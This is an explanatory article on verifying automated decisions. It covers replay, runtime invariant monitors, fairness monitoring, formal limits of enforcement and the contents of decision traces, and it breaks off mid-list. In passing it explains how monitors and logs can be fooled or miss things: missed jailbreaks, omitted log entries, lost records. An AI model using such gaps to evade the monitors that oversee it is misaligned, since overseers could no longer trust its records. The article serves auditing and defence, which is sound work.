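# Verifying AI decisions with runtime invariants, replayable traces and formal proof

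## What can be checked about an automated decision

An automated decision is an outcome that a computer program assigns to a case with little or no human judgment, as when a bank's program approves a loan or a tax office's program picks a return for audit. Many of these programs are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of outcomes. A classifier may be a few lines of handwritten code or a neural network whose weights were fitted to past cases during training. Verifying an automated decision means establishing, with evidence that someone other than the operator can examine, that the program did what it was supposed to do. Engineers can test each output against stated rules as the program produces it, record enough to reconstruct the decision later, run the decision again and compare the results, or prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. These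 methods establish different things, so it helps to decide first what someone might want to know.

### Input, score, threshold, outcome

Most classifiers use a decision function to turn the input into a number, then thresholds to turn that number into an outcome. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) writes the function as $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$, where $d$ is the number of properties on file about a person, often dozens or hundreds. The result $y = f(x)$ is either the decision itself or a risk score used to make it.

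A small lender will serve as the example throughout. It uses three properties:

score = 3 × income band − 4 × missed payments + 2 × years employed

The lender approves applicants who score 10 or more, refers those who score 7 to 9 to a person, and declines the rest. Applicant A is in income band 4, has missed one payment and has been in the job for three years. A scores 12 − 4 + 6 = 14 and gets the loan. Applicant B is in band 3, has missed one payment and has been in the job for two years. B scores 9 − 4 + 4 = 9, so the case goes to a person.

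The artefact is everything that determines the outcome apart from the applicant's own data. Here it consists of the three weights, the two cut-offs and the code that applies them, each pinned to a version. The cut-offs are easy to overlook because they can change while the formula stays the same. If the lender lowered its approval cut-off from 10 to 9, B would go from referral to approval, and a record of the score alone would not explain the change. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, describes a text classifier that answers YES, NO or TBD (a deferral, much like the lender's referral) and keeps its thresholds outside the model. Each prediction leaves a record of the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in use and the final label.

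### Four claims about one decision

Suppose someone disputes B's referral. An auditor may want to establish any of the following:

1. The record of the decision is complete and nobody has altered it.
2. The decision followed the stated rule.
3. The same artefact, given the same input, produces the same outcome again.
4. The outcome was right.

A machine can check that a decision followed a precisely written rule and that rerunning the decision gives the same outcome. It can detect alterations to a record, but it cannot detect omissions on its own. It mostly cannot check whether the outcome was right.

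Checking B's referral against the rule requires B's three inputs, the weights and the cut-offs. A program uses them to compute the score of 9, finds that 9 means "refer", and compares this with the outcome on file. Checking is harder when a claim covers many decisions. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" fails this test. "Every application decided in March followed version 3 of the scoring rule" also fails, but only because it omits the records, who writes them and the decision rule.

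The verdict on such a claim can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated violation is enough to contradict the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting it requires evidence that the records cover every case and that every case conforms. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose AI agent sends email. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a formal grant before any attachment leaves the firm. For one email, the only evidence of approval is a click in the chat window, and the server that issues grants has no grant on record. This contradicts the firm's claim, as long as the server's log is complete. For another email, a storage migration lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the verdict is undecidable. If undecidable were not a possible verdict, an operator could turn a violation into a pass by losing the log.

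Reproducing a decision does not show that it followed the rule. Suppose a programmer typed 2 instead of 4 as the weight on missed payments. B then scores 9 − 2 + 4 = 11 and is approved, today and on every rerun. Replay, which means recomputing a recorded decision and comparing the result with the record, would miss this error because the two results match. A decision can also follow the rule and fail to reproduce. If the lender's written rule sends one in twenty approved applicants, picked at random, to a person for quality control, a rerun may pick different applicants even though every decision complied with the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard remedy, which is to derive all the random choices from one small recorded number, the seed, and to prevent the operator from choosing the seed to suit itself.

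All these checks rely on the record of the decision, so faults in the record can make their results wrong. The useful form of record is a decision trace, which sets out the inputs, artefact versions, intermediate values, checks and outcome of one decision. An ordinary log is just a file, and Kroll and colleagues point out that someone can rewrite it to show events unrelated to what the software did. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before, makes later edits detectable. Few systems have this kind of protection, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches to AI agents that it surveyed.

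Even a perfect chain protects only the entries that were put into it. *AuditWeave* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident logging library, states that its design assumes events are recorded honestly when they are captured. Sealing a false entry does not make it true, and inspecting a log cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Zhao proposes reconciling the log with a second record that has a different writer and that every relevant event must pass through. For the lender, this could be the web form where applications arrive, whose count should match the number of logged decisions. An application that bypassed both the form and the log would still go unnoticed.

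What the designers chose to record also limits what an auditor can check. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control layer for AI agents, compares its own decision record with the log of a conventional admission controller, a checker that accepts or rejects one proposed object at a time. The comparison uses six questions an auditor might ask with only the record available. An auditor could answer all six from the decision record but only two from the log. The decision record's designers also chose the questions, so I would put little weight on the score. The four questions the log could not answer are more informative. Two were about alternatives to the chosen action, one was about which of several capabilities the system had selected, and one was about whether anybody could reproduce the decision.

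### Why "right" needs facts from outside

A's approval would be wrong if A were actually in income band 2. The correct score would then be 6 − 4 + 6 = 8, and a person should have seen the file. The program would still have computed the score correctly from the number it received, and a payslip would be needed to show that the number was false.

The approval could also be wrong because A stops paying next year. Kroll and colleagues count default risk among the things nobody can measure directly, so lenders estimate it from proxies such as credit history and income. The lender finds out whether A repays only after making the decision, and it never finds out whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

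The rule itself may also be bad. Four points per missed payment may be too harsh, or income band may be a proxy for something the lender cannot lawfully consider. Verification compares software with its specification, the formal statement of what the software is supposed to do. Kroll and colleagues say that a successful comparison does not show that the specification is correct, lawful or good policy.

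Chandrasekaran's classifier shows that a decision can be reproducible and still wrong. A reviewer can rerun its evaluation from stored commands and outputs and reconstruct the final routing from the stored thresholds, but Chandrasekaran explicitly distinguishes these properties from "a guarantee of correctness". The classifier was 82.6% accurate on 44,597 held-out test cases, so roughly 7,800 answers disagreed with the label. A faithful replay would reproduce those errors, and a reviewer can count them only because the test set came with labels from outside the model.

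In exceptional cases, the facts and the rule together determine the right decision. For example, a clinical trial's written criteria and a patient's condition determine, in principle, whether the patient qualifies. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses a logic solver to derive eligibility and leave a trace that others can rerun, instead of relying on a language model to assert an answer. Following the rule is then nearly the same as being right, but someone still has to get the patient's facts right and translate the criteria into logic without changing their meaning.

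### Procedural regularity

Much of this thinking goes back to Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers. They considered publishing source code neither necessary nor sufficient, although it was the obvious way to provide the transparency in automated processing that legal scholars had sought for twenty years. Publishing a tax office's audit criteria would show tax evaders what to avoid, and publishing a lender's files would expose private data. Publication also doesn't show that a rule was followed. A traveller whom airport security pulls aside can read the selection rule and still wonder whether an official chose her on a whim.

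They proposed a more modest baseline, procedural regularity: the institution makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. They trace it to the American doctrine of due process, under which rules must apply generally and must not target individuals. In a computer system it comes down to these assurances:

- The same policy produced every decision.
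- The operator fully specified the policy, and reliably recorded that choice, before knowing who the particular subjects would be.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

The timing requirement matters because a lender could change its rule to reject a particular applicant. Suppose the lender's approval bar was 9, a manager saw B's file and disliked it, and the lender then raised the bar to 10 for everyone. From then on the lender treats all applicants alike, and an auditor who compares B's outcome with the current rule finds a match. Only dependable evidence of when the lender fixed the rule would show that it did so after the manager saw B's file.

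Kroll and colleagues get that evidence from cryptographic commitments. Before applications open, the lender publishes a short string computed from its rule. The string reveals nothing about the rule. If a court later orders disclosure, the lender hands over the rule and an opening key, and anyone can confirm that the rule is the one it committed to. If the lender also commits to the input and the outcome, it can prove that the rule produces that outcome from that input without revealing any of the three.

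*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) observes that Kroll's preliminary analysis of the original protocol was informal and considered only how to hold the authority to account. The later version of the protocol adds digital signatures and has the applicant make a separate commitment to the input. These additions would prevent the lender from pretending that B had reported two missed payments, and B from falsely accusing the lender of changing the figure.

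None of this makes a rule fair. A lender can apply an unjust formula with perfect regularity, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. They argue for starting with regularity because testing a rule for discrimination, or anything else, is fruitless if nobody can determine which rule produced the decision. That seems correct to me, though it makes regularity only a precondition for fairness.

### Checking a decision and explaining it

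An applicant whom the lender turns down will probably ask why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. Even a good explanation does not verify the decision, as the lending example shows.

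Software that explains a decision after the fact ("post hoc") usually does so in one of two ways. Feature attribution estimates how much each input counted. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. B needed a score of 10 for approval and got 9, so there are at least three counterfactuals: B would have scored 13 with no missed payment, 12 with an income one band higher, or 11 with one more year in the job. All three are true, but the lender chooses which one B hears, and none of them shows that the lender used the same formula for A.

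Bordt and colleagues base their objection on that freedom of choice. When engineers debug their own model, those giving and receiving the explanation want the same thing, and post-hoc methods can help. A loan refusal is adversarial. The lender knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, and so has reason to offer one that reveals nothing helpful. A complex function gives the lender many more explanations to choose from than in B's case, and an outsider cannot detect how the lender chose. Testing the explanation helps little, because it can show at most that the explanation is consistent with the decision. It would usually be better to test the decisions directly.

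I find this persuasive for explanations offered as proof of good conduct, but such explanations can still be useful to B. If the missed payment is the bank's error, B needs to know that it lost them four points, and a cryptographic proof that the lender correctly computed 9 would not reveal that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale with the standard that an accurate attribution is a meaningful explanation only if the person can use it to contest, correct or object.

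The explanation for a decision can itself be checked. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats the stated reasons for an eligibility decision as claims and uses a solver to test whether they are consistent with the statute. If they are not, the solver identifies the conflicting provisions. A failed test shows that the justification is legally unsound, but the decision may still have been correct for unstated reasons.

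### When a neural network replaces the formula

If the lender replaced its weighted sum with a neural network and kept the same cut-offs, it could still record each decision, replay it and confirm that a score of 9 led to a referral. However, the replacement would change how much anyone could prove.

Consider an invariant, meaning a condition that must hold for every decision and that a program can test: an extra missed payment never improves an applicant's outcome. For the formula the proof takes one line. Write $f(i, m, e)$ for the score of an applicant with income band $i$, $m$ missed payments and $e$ years employed. Then

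$$f(i, m+1, e) - f(i, m, e) = -4$$

whatever the other inputs are, and a lower score never moves anyone into a better bracket. In a network no single weight plays the part of that −4. The effect of a missed payment can depend on everything else about the applicant, and proving its direction for all applicants calls for specialised solvers. The lender can easily run B's file with one missed payment and again with two, but that settles the matter only for B.

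The claim that a decision followed the stated rule also means less when a network makes the decision. The lender's formula exists in both a policy document and code, and comparing the two catches the mistyped weight. A network's learned rule exists only in its weights. Publishing the training code does not help much because, as Kroll and colleagues note, it reveals the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. Recomputing a decision from the weights therefore shows only that the network produces the same output again, which replay already established. To check more than that, somebody has to write down conditions separately from the network. Kroll and colleagues call such conditions a "specification", meaning the set of invariants that a program should have.

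Engineers can test such a condition on chosen inputs before release, but this doesn't show whether it holds for all other inputs. They can also attach a runtime monitor, a program that tests invariants while the system runs and can block, defer or flag a decision that violates one. Or they can prove that the condition holds for every input, in which case a correct monitor for it would never fire. Proof is the strongest option, but Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers should decide which invariants to guarantee before they build the system, and build it so that somebody can check them.

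## Checking invariants while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks only the cases that arrive, while a proof also covers inputs that nobody has submitted yet. Monitoring is therefore a smaller task, and a large model makes it only slightly harder because most monitors check only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

### How a monitor handles one application

Suppose B's application reaches the lender, and the scoring program computes a score of 9 and proposes a referral. Before the lender tells B anything, the monitor reads the three inputs, the score, the cut-offs in force and the proposed outcome. It checks each of its conditions against those values. If all the conditions hold, the referral goes ahead.

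If a condition fails, the monitor responds as the lender has specified. It can block the decision until an engineer has looked at it, or fall back on a simpler rule that the lender trusts, such as the old formula when a neural network does the scoring. It can also send the file to a person, or log the failure and let the decision through. The choice depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. A loan applicant can usually wait a day, but a monitor that switches off a car's autopilot has to hand control to something safer.

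A monitor can prevent a bad decision only if it runs before the decision takes effect. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that generates such monitors for AI agents from a single policy file. Just before an agent calls a tool, the monitor runs detectors on the proposed call, such as one for personal data. It compares their scores with thresholds, returns "allow" or "deny", and writes the scores and the branch taken to a trace. Checking afterwards doesn't delay the decision, but the monitor can then only report a bad one.

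What a monitor has to read depends on the invariant. The lender might want all of these:

| The invariant concerns | Lending example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| One record | The recorded score equals the formula | The record and the rule |
| Two runs compared | One more missed payment never improves the outcome | A second run of the same classifier |
| A sequence of events | A referred case has a reviewer before it closes | Memory of what has happened to the case |
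| A population | Approval rates in two groups differ by at most 5 points | Counts over many decisions, and a margin of error |

Checks on a single record take the least computation. The monitor can test that the inputs lie in range, that the score equals the formula and that the outcome matches the threshold. The formula check would catch the mistyped weight from the previous section, because the program records 11 for B and the monitor computes 9. This check works only if somebody wrote the monitor from the policy document. If the programmer copied the formula from the scoring program, both contain the same wrong weight and the check passes.

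### When there is no formula to compare with

The monitor has no formula to check a neural network against, though the range and threshold checks still work. Engineers can catch more errors by looking for outputs that cannot all be right. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies assertions, which are lines of code that test a condition in the middle of an ordinary program, to model outputs. A model assertion is any function that reads recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means the function flags nothing.

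One of their assertions fires when a vehicle detector finds a car in one video frame, misses it in the next and finds it again in the one after. Another compares the boxes that a camera model draws around vehicles with those from a laser-ranging model. A third fires when a heart-rhythm classifier switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation.

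Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions, none longer than 60 lines including helper functions. For each assertion, they checked 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand and found that the model had made a mistake in 88% to 100% of them, depending on the assertion. In the video data, the model made some of these errors with high confidence, around the 94th percentile, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence outputs would have missed them.

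These are good numbers for a few dozen lines of code, but they measure only how often an alarm was right, not how many errors set off no alarm. The assertion scored 100% on the television-news footage, but that footage came from segments the research lab already knew to be problematic. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested the assertions in real-time systems, where a slow check can be worse than no check.

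Developers can also use flagged cases to retrain the model. For some assertions, the software can propose a corrected label, such as the class the model gave the same object in most other frames. Kang and colleagues retrained the video detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of them flagged, without any new human labels. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9.

Checking the rule about missed payments requires a comparison that the lender's ordinary records don't contain, so the monitor can run B's file again with two missed payments instead of one. The formula gives 5, which means a decline. This is no better than B's original referral, so the check passes. With a network, the test is the same and takes one extra call to the model, but a pass still shows only that the rule holds for B.

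A monitor can also wait for a comparable case to turn up. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, store every past decision and compare each new one with its near neighbours. Their rule is that similar applicants must get similar outcomes. A classifier $D$ breaks it on applicants $p$ and $q$ if

$$\mathrm{dist}_{\text{in}}(p, q) \le \epsilon \quad \text{but} \quad \mathrm{dist}_{\text{out}}(D(p), D(q)) > \delta,$$

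where the first distance compares the inputs, the second compares the outputs, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are tolerances fixed in advance. When a new decision breaks the rule, the monitor returns every earlier case that conflicts with it, so that a person can look at them side by side.

The search is the slowest part of the check. Comparing a new case with $n$ stored ones, each described by $d$ numbers, takes time proportional to $d \cdot n$, so the search slows as the log grows. Gupta and colleagues reduce this time with better indexes and parallel search. They report detection times from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision on networks with more than 350 million parameters. Models trained specifically to be robust broke the rule less often, but still broke it a considerable number of times.

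This monitor can raise an alarm when there is no error. An applicant identical to B except for one more year in the job scores 11 under the formula and gets the loan, while B gets a referral. If the lender counts a one-year difference as "similar", the monitor flags the pair, although both decisions followed the rule. Any classifier with a cut-off treats some nearly identical inputs differently. Gupta and colleagues count only the pairs that actually occur, which helps when few inputs fall near the cut-off. A lender with many applicants scoring around 9 and 10 would get frequent alarms, and would have to decide whether they come from a fault in the program or a cut-off that is too abrupt.

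### Permitted steps, forbidden combinations

To check that a referred case has a reviewer before it closes, the monitor must track whether each case is awaiting review. A referral puts the case into a state called "review owed", and a reviewer's decision takes it out. That state has no permitted transition to closed, so the monitor rejects any attempt to close the case while it is there.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider calls this kind of machine a security automaton. His simplest example prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Each action is allowed on its own, and only the order can violate the policy. Conditions like this are path invariants, because a monitor has to judge the whole path of steps.

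Suppose the lender lets a clerk both correct the inputs on a file and release approvals. B's file scores 9. The clerk falsely changes B's years in the job from 2 to 3, the program recomputes the score as 11, and the same clerk releases the loan. Every check on a single record passes: 3 years is in range, 11 matches the formula, and 11 means approval. A path invariant that prohibits the last person who edited the inputs from releasing the outcome would stop the loan, provided the monitor keeps a record of who made the edit.

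AI agents make such paths longer and harder to foresee. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving an agent's skills one by one is not enough, because components that are harmless alone can do harm together. The proposed design approves the whole path, along with the data, identities and resources it uses. The evidence for the design is thin so far. A small reference model of its data-access rules matched its specification on all 1,024 combinations of synthetic faults, but Liu and colleagues describe this as a conformance result, not a measure of safety in production.

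Speed looks like a minor obstacle. Liu and colleagues cite a measurement of 0.021 milliseconds per request for evaluating invariants in another agent runtime. They treat this as a lower bound for their own design, which would also have to assemble and validate the path. Keeping the history may be harder. The policy language that Chen and colleagues use has no mutable state, and the surrounding framework keeps track of the workflow. A gate built that way can apply "no sending after reading" only if the framework signals that a read has taken place.

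Path invariants also tend to block harmless actions. A rule against sending messages after reading a file is meant to prevent leaks, but most messages leak nothing. Schneider explains that a monitor cannot prohibit only the leaks, because a single execution doesn't reveal whether information flowed from the file into a message. That depends partly on what the message would have contained if the file had been different. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check, which also prohibits harmless executions.

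### Which properties a monitor can enforce

That example is an instance of a general result. Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when it is about to violate a policy. Such a monitor must evaluate each execution by itself, since it has no access to other executions that might have happened. It also has no access to later steps, so it must halt an execution that begins unacceptably, even if a later step would have corrected the problem. Any rejection must come after a finite number of steps.

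Policies that meet these requirements are safety properties, which stipulate that some bad thing never happens. Write $\sigma$ for an execution, $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps and $\Gamma$ for the set of executions that satisfy the property. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite prefix that no continuation $\tau$ can repair:

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \implies \exists i \; \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

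Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and not every safety property. Several monitors running together enforce all their policies, so the lender can add checks without redesigning the old ones.

A lender cannot detect a violation of the rule "every referred case eventually gets a reviewer" by monitoring, because however long B has waited, a reviewer could still pick up the file tomorrow. The rule is therefore not a safety property, but adding a deadline makes it one. If a reviewer must take the case within ten working days, a log that reaches the eleventh day without one is a violation whatever happens next. Schneider does the same for access to a shared resource by setting a maximum waiting time.

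The deadline lets the monitor detect a violation, but halting the program wouldn't prevent one. To do that, the monitor would have to assign a reviewer itself on day ten. Monitors that can insert missing actions or suppress unwanted ones can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class.

The theory of detection is called monitorability, the study of whether observing a run can ever determine if a property holds. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* warns that people sometimes confuse monitoring with enforcement, since both involve observing a running system.

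*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) also describes how the definition of a monitorable property widened. It originally covered only a strict subset of the safety properties, and later covered any property on which a monitor can reach a positive or negative verdict after a finite run.

Current terminology classifies prefixes, the beginnings of runs. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) defines a prefix as bad if every continuation violates the property and good if every continuation satisfies it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) adds the ugly prefix, after which no continuation produces a verdict. For the property "every referred case eventually gets a reviewer", every possible log is ugly. Definitions of monitorability differ in how many ugly prefixes they allow. In the versions that *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) takes from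 Pnueli and Zaks, weak monitorability requires that a verdict be reachable from at least one partial run, and strong monitorability requires that one be reachable from every partial run. An auditor can therefore ask an operator who claims to monitor a property which log would make the monitor report a violation.

Applied to all possible applicants, the missed-payments rule covers many runs, most of which never take place. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) extends monitorability to properties of this kind by letting the monitor observe a finite set of runs instead of one. A property is monitorable if every such set can be extended to one that proves or refutes it. The lender can refute the rule with a single pair of runs in which an extra missed payment helps the applicant, but no number of passing pairs shows that the rule holds for untested applicants.

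"The label is correct" fails for a more basic reason, which is that the trace doesn't show whether an applicant told the truth. If A told the truth and another applicant, in income band 2, lied to submit an identical application, the monitor would read the same values in both cases and have to return the same verdict, so it would be wrong about one of them. No other condition on the trace could fix this. Chen and colleagues describe the same limit for their gates. If a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, gives a real jailbreak a score of 0.05, the trace will be clean even though the decision is wrong.

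Sometimes the outcome that shows whether a decision was right becomes known later and can be added to the trace. "No approved applicant defaults within two years" is a safety property, and the log entry for a default within that period completes a bad prefix, but by then the lender has lost the money. Model assertions can sometimes catch an error at the time of the decision. If the camera and the laser disagree about a car, at least one of them is wrong, though both may be wrong even when they agree.

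### Approval rates can only be estimated

The lender can compute last month's approval rates for two groups exactly by counting. But a claim about how its scoring treats the groups in general is about a long-run average, which no finite log can establish because later decisions could always change it. A monitor can still estimate the gap between the groups, with a margin of error.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, build monitors that do this after every decision, using a bank's lending as one of their examples. One of their measures is demographic parity, the difference between the approval rates of two groups. When the monitor can observe every relevant state of the process, the margin of error after $t$ observations is

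$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{(b-a)^2}{2t}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest values the measure can take and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. A difference between two rates lies between −1 and 1, so $b - a = 2$. Each observation pairs one applicant from each group.

Suppose the lender approves 62% of one group and 55% of the other, and accepts a 5% chance of error. The estimated gap is 7 percentage points. After 1,000 applicants from each group, the margin of error is 8.6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from −1.6 to 15.6, which includes no gap. After 10,000 from each group, the margin falls to 2.7 points and the interval runs from 4.3 to 9.7. That rules out equal approval rates, but it doesn't settle whether the gap exceeds the 5 points in the lender's invariant.

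This margin is valid at any single moment that the lender picks in advance. A monitor that updates after every decision and raises an alarm the first time its interval excludes zero has thousands of chances to raise a false one. Henzinger and colleagues therefore give a wider, uniform margin, which guarantees with 95% probability that the true value lies inside every interval the monitor ever produces. In this example, their formula gives a margin of about 18.9 points after 1,000 applicants per group and 6.2 points after 10,000. The uniform margin is the better choice for a lender that wants automatic alarms, although the alarms will come later.

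The monitors run quickly, taking between 13 and 54 microseconds per update on a 2017 laptop with simulated lending and college-admission data. The amount of data they need is a bigger problem, especially when they cannot observe everything that drives the process. In one simulation, Henzinger and colleagues hid the applicants' credit scores and other variables from the monitor. The margin then depended on a bound on how long the starting state affects the process, and the bound they used was very conservative. After about 700 million steps, the interval still covered every possible value. Getting the margin for demographic parity down to 0.1 would take around $10^{12}$ observations, more than any lender will ever have.

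The method also assumes that the lender's criteria stay the same. If the lender changes its scoring rule, earlier observations no longer describe the rule in use. The monitor should then start again, and the margin is wide again. A lender that updates its model every month may never collect enough decisions under one version to detect a modest gap.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) makes fairness monitors easier to write. An analyst can state demographic parity in one line, as a trigger that fires when the difference between two conditional probabilities exceeds a threshold. The researchers also monitored equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups, on records from COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The new notation cut the true-positive part of that specification from 30 lines to 13. Because equalized odds requires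 the true outcome, the specification checks whether a defendant reoffended within two years of the screening, and a live monitor would have to wait that long for its data.

Baumeister and colleagues also ran FairMon on the European Union's database of content-moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store consistently automated more than 90% of its moderation decisions in Italian and English. For German, the daily share often dropped below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. This suggests that staffing affects who gets a human moderator, but it doesn't show whether the automated decisions were any worse. FairMon's triggers compare observed frequencies with a threshold. An analyst can stabilise an estimate from scarce data by pulling it towards a prior value, but this doesn't provide a confidence bound, so an early alarm may still be due to chance.

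### Errors that nobody foresaw

A common objection to monitors, which has some merit, is that they catch only the errors somebody thought of. Kang and colleagues wrote their assertions for systematic errors that users had already reported, and a lender that never imagined a clerk editing B's file would have no rule against it.

Checking general relations between decisions is a partial answer. Gupta and colleagues' monitor can find applicants whom a network treats inconsistently, without anyone having to predict which applicants those will be. But it detects only inconsistency, so if a network wrongly declined everyone in income band 3, the monitor would not flag those decisions within that band, because similar applicants there would get the same result.

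Another reply is to let software find the invariants. A mining program searches past decisions for conditions that always held and turns them into checks. It might find a pattern that no employee had noticed, such as that nobody with less than a year in the job ever got a loan. But a condition can hold in every past case by accident. An applicant in band 5 with no missed payments and less than a year in the job scores 15 and should be approved under the formula. If no such person had applied before, the mined check would flag the first such approval.

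False alarms add up quickly because most decisions are sound. Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a month and gets 20 of them wrong. A mined check that catches 15 of those errors and wrongly flags 2% of the sound decisions produces about 215 alarms, about 200 of them false. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 93% of the flagged files will soon stop reading them carefully. By contrast, the worst handwritten assertion that Kang and colleagues tested was right in 88% of its sampled alarms.

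Mining can also turn existing errors into invariants. If the lender ran for a year with the mistyped weight of 2, every record from that year would fit the wrong formula, and a mining program would adopt it as an invariant. The monitor would then raise an alarm when somebody corrected the weight. Automatically proposed checks for AI agents have a related weakness. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that programs for improving agent systems proposed guardrails against kinds of failure that had never occurred. A lender would do well to have mined checks only log their alarms at first, and to let a check block decisions only after a person has read a sample of its alarms and can explain why the condition should hold.

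## What a decision trace must contain and how it is protected

A monitor can check B's referral in milliseconds, but B may not dispute it until months later. By then the lender may have changed its weights and cut-offs, and an auditor has only what the program recorded at the time of the referral. That record, the decision trace, must contain enough for an outsider to repeat the checks. The lender must also store it in a way that exposes any later changes to it.

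### B's trace, field by field

Here is a full trace for B, with an invented case number, date and digests. For each field, the last column gives a question that an auditor could not answer without it.

| Field | B's entry | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 20417, 12 March, 10:14:07 | Which rules were in force? |
| Inputs | Income band 3, 1 missed payment, 2 years employed | Does the score follow from the facts on file? |
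| Source of each input | Payslip, credit bureau report, B's own statement | Who supplied a figure that turns out to be false? |
| Artefact digests | Scoring code `5e0c…`, weights `b71a…` | Did the approved program make this decision? |
| Score and its parts | 9 − 4 + 4 = 9 | Did the program compute what the formula requires? |
| Threshold policy | Version 5: approve from 10, refer 7 to 9, decline below 7 | Was a referral the right outcome for this score? |
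| Checks run | Range, formula, threshold: passed. Missed-payments comparison: not run | Which conditions did the monitor test? |
| Outcome | Refer | What did the program decide? |
| Reviewer | Review owed, nobody assigned yet | Did a person decide, and who? |

A digest is a short string computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the digest. The two digests in the trace identify the exact code and weights, so the lender doesn't have to copy them into every record. The lender still has to keep the files, because nobody can reconstruct them from the digests.

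The trace includes the score, even though an auditor can work out 9 from the inputs and the weights, because the auditor needs to know what the program actually computed. If a bug had produced 8, the outcome would still have been a referral, and only the recorded score would reveal the bug.

The list of checks has to distinguish a check that passed from one that never ran. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents that sends policy questions to a separate program. If that program isn't installed, the recorder issues a warning and allows almost every request. A trace that recorded only "allowed" would look the same whether or not the program had evaluated the policy.

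A blank field causes a similar problem. If the reviewer field were empty, an auditor couldn't tell whether nobody had reviewed B's file or the program had failed to record the review. *Auditable Agents* suggests that programs may need to mark explicitly when each phase of a case starts and ends. When a reviewer decides, the program should write a second record that refers to the first, because editing the first would look like tampering.

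Some decision traces also need a field for the options the program rejected. The cut-offs already show what else could have happened to B, but a warehouse robot's options depend on what is in front of it. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) therefore logs the rejected actions and the conditions that would have changed the choice. In one simulated case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the trace shows that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

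Temel counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason. The paper reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions met this test, but it also counts 23 incomplete records, which would leave 95.4%. The measure shows only that the fields were present, so a decision logged with a false reason would still count.

### One missing field

Suppose the program leaves the threshold policy out of B's trace. The auditor sees a score of 9 and a referral. The referral was right if the approval cut-off was 10 that day and wrong if the lender had already lowered it to 9. Neither B's payslip nor a longer record of how the program calculated the score would show which cut-off applied.

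*Auditable Agents* states this as a general result. Let $\pi$ be a policy that a program can check, $F_\pi$ the fields needed to check it, and $\hat{F}(s)$ the fields that the record preserves about step $s$. The policy is decidable only if

$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat{F}(s),$$

where $S_\pi$ contains the steps that could supply evidence. If a required field is missing from all of them, the policy is undecidable, however much else the program logged. For B's referral the required fields are the score, the cut-offs and the outcome.

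This follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable", but it shows precisely how the record format limits which rules anyone can check later.

The result is slightly too strict if taken literally, because an incomplete record can still prove a violation. For example, if every approval needs a score of at least 10 and a named approver, a record of an approval at a score of 8 proves a violation even if the approver's name is missing.

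A value missing from the trace can be recovered later only if it still exists somewhere else. The lender might find the cut-offs in an old configuration file, but it would then have to show that the file was in use on 12 March.

Being able to check a policy is one of five dimensions that *Auditable Agents* considers necessary for a defensible verdict:

- Action recoverability: the record shows what happened in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that mentions scoring B but omits the inputs falls short.
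- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes the steps around the decision, such as retries, handovers and approvals.
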